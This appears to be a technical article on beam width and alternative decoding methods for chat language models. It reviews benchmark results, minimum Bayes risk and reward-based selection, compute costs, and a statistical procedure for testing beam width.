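The number of plausible replies grows quickly with length. Even at a low branching factor of 1.2, a three-token reply has the equivalent of about 1.7 equally likely versions, a 20-token reply about 38, and a 100-token reply about 80 million. Eight beams can cover most of the probability at three tokens but almost none at 100. Probable translations of a sentence also tend to mean much the same thing, while probable replies about someone's weekend tend to differ in meaning.

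In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared 14 decoding methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with and without chat tuning. They ran beam search with four and eight beams and reported the better result for each dataset. The table shows these beam search scores beside those for greedy decoding and sampling at the best temperature. Higher scores are better.

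| Task (dataset) | Base, greedy | Base, beams | Base, sampling | Chat, greedy | Chat, beams | Chat, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 17.8 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 21.6 | 20.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.9 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | 27.2 | 21.9 | 27.1 | 16.4 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
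| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 23.4 | 20.7 | 23.4 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 22.7 |
| German to English | 28.8 | 30.1 | 28.6 | – | – | – |
| English to German | 22.6 | 24.0 | 22.6 | – | – | – |
| Chinese to English | 19.4 | 20.1 | 19.3 | – | – | – |
| English to Chinese | 15.2 | 14.5 | 15.2 | – | – | – |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 62.9 | 64.4 | 63.7 | 50.6 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 60.8 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
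| Continuing news articles | 40.1 | 41.3 | 95.4 | 58.3 | 71.0 | 83.8 |
| Continuing Wikipedia articles | 23.5 | 27.4 | 94.5 | 77.7 | 87.2 | 80.5 |
| Continuing books | 13.1 | 17.5 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 94.9 | 96.6 |
| Correct facts in biographies | – | – | – | 44.7 | 47.8 | 45.1 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | – | – | – | 76.4 | 77.9 | 77.8 |

With the base model, beam search beat greedy decoding on 11 of 14 datasets. The exceptions were the two summarization datasets and translation into Chinese, so a task with few acceptable answers doesn't guarantee a gain. With the chat-tuned model, beam search beat greedy decoding on all 12 datasets. Some of these gains are inflated because the beam search scores are the better of two results, which would be higher than a typical result even if width had no effect. Sampling benefited even more from this kind of selection, because the researchers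 chose from nine temperatures.

The scores for continuing articles and books come from MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones. With the base model, sampling scored above 90, while beam search scored below 42 because its texts were so repetitive. Chat tuning removed most of the repetition, and beam search then came much closer to human text than greedy decoding did. This result is some evidence against the idea that extra beams make a chat model less human-like, although it concerns articles and books rather than conversation and doesn't distinguish four beams from eight. Shi and colleagues also found that the chat-tuned model's results changed little when they used one fixed width for every task.

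The gains also disappeared in the largest model. On school mathematics, beam search raised the 7-billion-parameter chat model's score by 4.0 points and the 13-billion one's by 5.2, but lowered the 70-billion one's by 1.1. On news articles, the changes were +12.7, +7.1 and −3.5. Shi and colleagues advise developers who can't tune their settings to use beam search with chat-tuned models, but their results offer little support for doing so with large ones.

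The evidence on following instructions is weaker still. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares one model's replies to 805 prompts with another's. The gain of 1.5 points in the table amounts to 12 prompts, about the standard error of a single win rate. Wu and colleagues tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models on a later version, which corrects for the judge's preference for long replies. Ten beams raised the win rate by 0.4 points for the smallest model and lowered it by 0.3 to 1.3 points for the other four. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a judge scores from 1 to 10, ten beams lowered the average score by 0.09. These differences are too small to show that ten beams do harm, but they give no sign of a benefit.

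### Recent translation models

Translation remains the clearest case for beam search. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) translated 997 English sentences into each of 124 languages with NLLB-200, a 3.3-billion-parameter translation model, using beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The best width varied widely between target languages, and for languages with certain kinds of grammar a wider beam found much more probable translations. Some of the variation in the best width could be chance, because if widths of 3, 5 and 7 scored about the same, small random differences could decide which scored highest for each language.

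The researchers also tested Tower+, a 9-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation. Its translation quality also differed greatly between languages, but fewer grammatical features explained the differences, and the researchers call for more experiments with models of this type. Findings about beam width from NLLB-200 may therefore not apply to general language models that translate.

For a language with little training data, *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026) reports that gains diminished above four beams while the time needed grew almost in proportion to the width, so four was the compromise between quality and speed.

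### Measuring uncertainty in short answers

Extra beams can also be useful without changing the reply. If a model's other likely answers to a question disagree with the one it gave, that answer is less trustworthy. The usual way to check this is to sample perhaps ten more answers and measure how much they differ from the first. But when answers are short, many samples are identical. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (December 2025) reports that 30% to 50% of samples were duplicates for answers of two to four tokens.

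Beam search always returns texts that differ from one another, so the researchers replaced the ten samples with ten beams. They weighted each answer by its share of the beams' total probability, so that very unlikely answers counted for little. They tested this method on six question-answering datasets with base and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.

The main measure is how much the quality of the remaining answers improves after discarding the most uncertain ones. A score of 0 means the uncertainty estimates are no better than chance, and 1 means they put the answers in the ideal order. With the simplest method, beams raised the score from 0.379 to 0.417 for the chat-tuned Llama and from 0.206 to 0.252 for the chat-tuned Gemma, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 for the base Qwen. Many of the individual differences are within the margin of error, but nearly all are improvements.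 On one dataset, three to five beams gave most of the benefit.

The advantage depends on length. For the base Gemma model, it became negligible at about seven tokens, where samples contained fewer duplicates. A formula in the paper explains why. Sampling has a random error that shrinks as the number of answers, M, grows. Beams have no random error, but they miss every answer outside the beam. They are certain to be more accurate on average if they cover more than

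1 − 1/(2√M)

of the total probability. For ten beams, that is 84%. About 23% of the questions in one dataset met this condition, and 30% to 40% of those with answers of up to three tokens did. Beams can still do better below the threshold, because the formula allows for the worst case.

These were factual questions with right answers. In small talk, disagreement between likely replies is normal and doesn't mean any of them is wrong.

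### Choosing the most representative reply

A model often splits probability among good replies that mean nearly the same thing. Suppose the user asks about a weekend, and the beam ends with "I was ill" at a probability of 0.12, "It was really fun" at 0.10 and "It was fun" at 0.09. Ordinary beam search returns "I was ill", although the two replies that describe a fun weekend have a combined probability of 0.19.

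Borgeaud and Emerson (2019), in *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, treat this as vote splitting, which occurs in elections when similar candidates divide their supporters. Their remedy, range voting, lets every text v in the beam vote for every candidate c:

score(c) = Σ_v P(v) · sim(v, c)

P(v) is the probability of v, and sim measures the similarity of two replies on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two replies about a fun weekend have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the reply about illness, "I was ill" scores 0.12, "It was really fun" scores 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.172 and "It was fun" scores 0.170. The method therefore returns "It was really fun".

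Voting of this kind needs at least three beams. If there are only two candidates and their similarity s is the same in both directions, their scores differ by (P₁ − P₂)(1 − s), so the more probable one always wins.

Borgeaud and Emerson tested the method on image captions and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with human captions. The table shows three ways of measuring similarity.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
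|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 25.4 | 26.8 | 27.2 | 26.3 |
| Voting by the model's internal states | 25.4 | 26.8 | 28.0 | 28.2 |
| Voting by BLEU, smoothed | 25.4 | 26.8 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
| Voting by shared single words | 25.4 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 24.6 |

With a good measure of similarity, captions kept improving as the beam width grew to 100. The last row shows that the choice of measure matters. The measure used there counts how many of the voter's words appear in the candidate, so a longer caption can collect more votes just by containing more words. Vote splitting also describes how a copied sentence can outrank many good translations in ordinary beam search.

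Minimum Bayes risk decoding rests on the same principle. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes it as choosing the output with the lowest expected error instead of the highest probability. In the usual version, the program samples N replies and returns the one with the highest average similarity to the others. The average doesn't need to be weighted by probability because more probable replies are sampled more often. A majority vote over answers to a mathematics problem is a special case, in which the similarity is 1 if two final answers match and 0 if they don't. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the chat-tuned Llama 2 model scored about 37% on school mathematics with a majority vote over 20 samples, against 28.8% with beam search.

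Wu and colleagues tested the method on instructions. They sampled 30 replies to each prompt at a temperature of 0.3 and tried several rules for choosing among them. One rule used Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge replies, to score each reply using another reply as the reference answer. The table shows the change from greedy decoding, averaged over the five chat models.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, points | MT-Bench, scale of 1 to 10 |
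|---|---|---|
| 10 beams, most probable reply | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| 30 samples, longest reply | −3.51 | −0.04 |
| 30 samples, most similar by shared words | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| 30 samples, most similar by text embeddings | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| 30 samples, highest score from Prometheus alone | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| 30 samples, highest average score against the other replies | +3.62 | +0.28 |

All the rows except the first use the same 30 replies, so the selection rule alone made a difference of about seven points. Counting shared words, which is close to range voting, gave a modest gain. The best rule gave a larger gain, which levelled off at about 20 candidates for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

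A representative reply isn't necessarily interesting. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) used minimum Bayes risk to choose among candidates from a beam. Ten candidates gave the best word overlap with human translations, but three gave the best score on COMET, a metric meant to reflect meaning. The paper suggests that a larger pool favours safe, common phrasing. In small talk, that could make replies more monotonous.

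### Rescoring candidates

A program can also use best-of-n selection, shown in the table above as choosing by Prometheus alone. This scored 1.74 points higher than greedy decoding, about half the gain from comparing the replies with one another. The gain depends heavily on the judge. With JudgeLM-7b, a judge of similar size, best-of-n selection changed the MT-Bench average by −0.01, while comparing the replies with one another still raised it by 0.22. Wu and colleagues suggest that averaging over many comparisons reduces the effect of a judge's individual mistakes.

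Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, combined the two ideas:

score(y) = R(x, y) + β × (average similarity of y to the other samples)

R is the reward model's score. When that score is unreliable, the second term keeps the choice close to what the language model usually writes. The researchers sampled up to 128 replies to each of 805 instructions, chose among them with three fairly weak reward models, and judged the chosen replies with a stronger one. In most settings, using both terms scored higher than using either alone, but the researchers did not check this result with human raters.

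Beam search can also use a preference score. In *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a large model extended each partial reply with several sampled passages. The search kept the extensions with the highest ratio of probability under a small preference-trained model to probability under the same model before that training. Alignment-aware decoding uses the same ratio. The method raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model's win rate on the length-corrected AlpacaEval from 34.4% to 37.9%. Keeping several partial replies can evidently help with open-ended instructions when the score reflects preference, so the weak point of ordinary beam search is more likely its use of probability as the score than the number of beams.

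### What it costs, and where it is available

With k beams, a model does about k times as much computation for each new token, but the delay can grow by much less because a graphics processor handles several texts at once. Shi and colleagues measured delays of 1.13 to 1.41 times those of greedy decoding on a single processor with one request at a time, and the ratio rose with the length of the text. On a busy server, extra beams take the place of other people's requests, so each request is likely to use closer to k times as much of the server's capacity.

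Memory use also grows with beam width, because the model stores intermediate results for every token in every partial text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at the usual precision, these take about 131 kilobytes per token, so a 1,000-token reply needs about 0.13 gigabytes with one beam and just over 1 gigabyte with eight. The beams can share what the model stores for the prompt.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding takes more computation because comparing each of 30 replies with the other 29 requires 870 judgements per prompt. Wu and colleagues avoided these comparisons at inference by using DPO to train models on the replies the method chose. After three rounds of training, a 7-billion-parameter model using greedy decoding had a win rate of 8.9%, up from 5.2% before training. The original model had a win rate of 10.0% with minimum Bayes risk decoding.

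People who run a model themselves can set the number of beams in both Transformers and vLLM, according to the documentation. Commercial services have offered less choice. In 2024, Shi and colleagues noted that users could change only the temperature and the nucleus threshold in OpenAI's interfaces for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Wang and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that greedy decoding is commonly available in standard interfaces, and Aboulalaâ wrote a month later that conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search. Developers who use a commercial service will probably have to request several samples and choose among them, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

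### Testing width on one's own model

The following test compares widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

1. Collect prompts from real use, including the earlier turns of each conversation. Set some aside for a final check.
2. Turn sampling off and fix everything else: the model version, the length exponent α, the stopping rule, the maximum length and any ban on repetition.
3. Check that a width of 1 gives the same replies as greedy decoding. The doubts about the Llama 3 study's baseline show why this is worth doing.
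4. Generate a reply to every prompt at every width.
5. For each reply, record the log-probability, the score the program actually used, the lowest token probability and its position, the length, and the share of phrases that repeat.
6. Show people the replies from each wider beam next to those from one beam, in random order and without saying which is which. Leave out pairs in which both replies are identical, but count them.
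7. Repeat the comparison between the best width and one beam on the prompts set aside, because the best of several results is usually partly luck.

A longer reply has more chances to contain an unlikely token, so it is best to compare the lowest token probability between replies of similar length. Recording the search discrepancy as well would show whether the model had a much more likely token available.

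Length can also distort people's choices. One way to allow for it is to fit the model

log [p / (1 − p)] = a + b · (difference in length)

where p is the probability that someone prefers the wider beam's reply. The constant a describes the preference between replies of equal length. If a is 0.2, people prefer the wider beam's reply 55% of the time at equal length. It makes sense to report the uncorrected figure too. That figure shows which setting people like better, while the corrected one shows whether width matters for any reason besides length.

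Human-likeness needs a separate test against replies that people really wrote, preferably with other raters.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose people prefer the wider beam's reply in 55% of 400 comparisons. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400), or about 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50%, which would mean almost no preference, to about 60%, which would be a substantial one.

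If the true rate is 55%, a test with 400 comparisons has about a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The table shows how many comparisons are needed for an 80% chance.

| True preference for one width | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |

Testing three beam widths against a single beam raises the probability that at least one will appear better by chance. A simple correction for this widens each confidence interval, so a 55% win rate over 400 comparisons has an interval of about 49% to 61%.

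These figures assume that every comparison uses a different prompt. Ten people judging the same pair of replies provide much less information about a width than ten people judging ten pairs. Prompts that produce the same reply at both widths don't yield a comparison, so if 60% of replies are identical, 400 comparisons require 1,000 prompts. A 55% preference for the wider beam then means that it gave the better reply for 220 prompts and the worse one for 180, a net gain on only 4% of all prompts.

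### What the readings point to

The recorded values can help explain why a wider beam did worse. The table lists the most likely causes, which can also occur together.

| Reading as the beam widens | Probable fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Replies differ between runs with the same settings | Sampling is still on | Turn it off and repeat the test |
| Log-probability rises and replies stop after a sentence or less | The raw score favours early endings | Use length normalisation |
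| Replies grow longer and repeat phrases | Length normalisation rewards predictable repetition | Lower α or restrict repetition |
| A very unlikely token near the start leads into very predictable text | The search is finding odd openings | Limit the search discrepancy |
| Long passages match the prompt | The model is copying | Limit the search discrepancy or penalise copying |
| The program's own score often falls | The search dropped a better text or stopped too early | Check the stopping rule and keep the best result from all smaller widths |
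| A reward model's score rises but people's preference doesn't | The search is exploiting errors in the reward | Use another reward model or fewer candidates |
| Nothing looks wrong, but people prefer one beam | Probability is a poor guide to what they like | Choose among candidates by similarity or preference |

If most replies are identical at every width, or people show no clear preference, one beam is the sensible choice because it needs the least computation. Otherwise, the best choice is the narrowest beam whose replies people still prefer to those from one beam on the fresh prompts.
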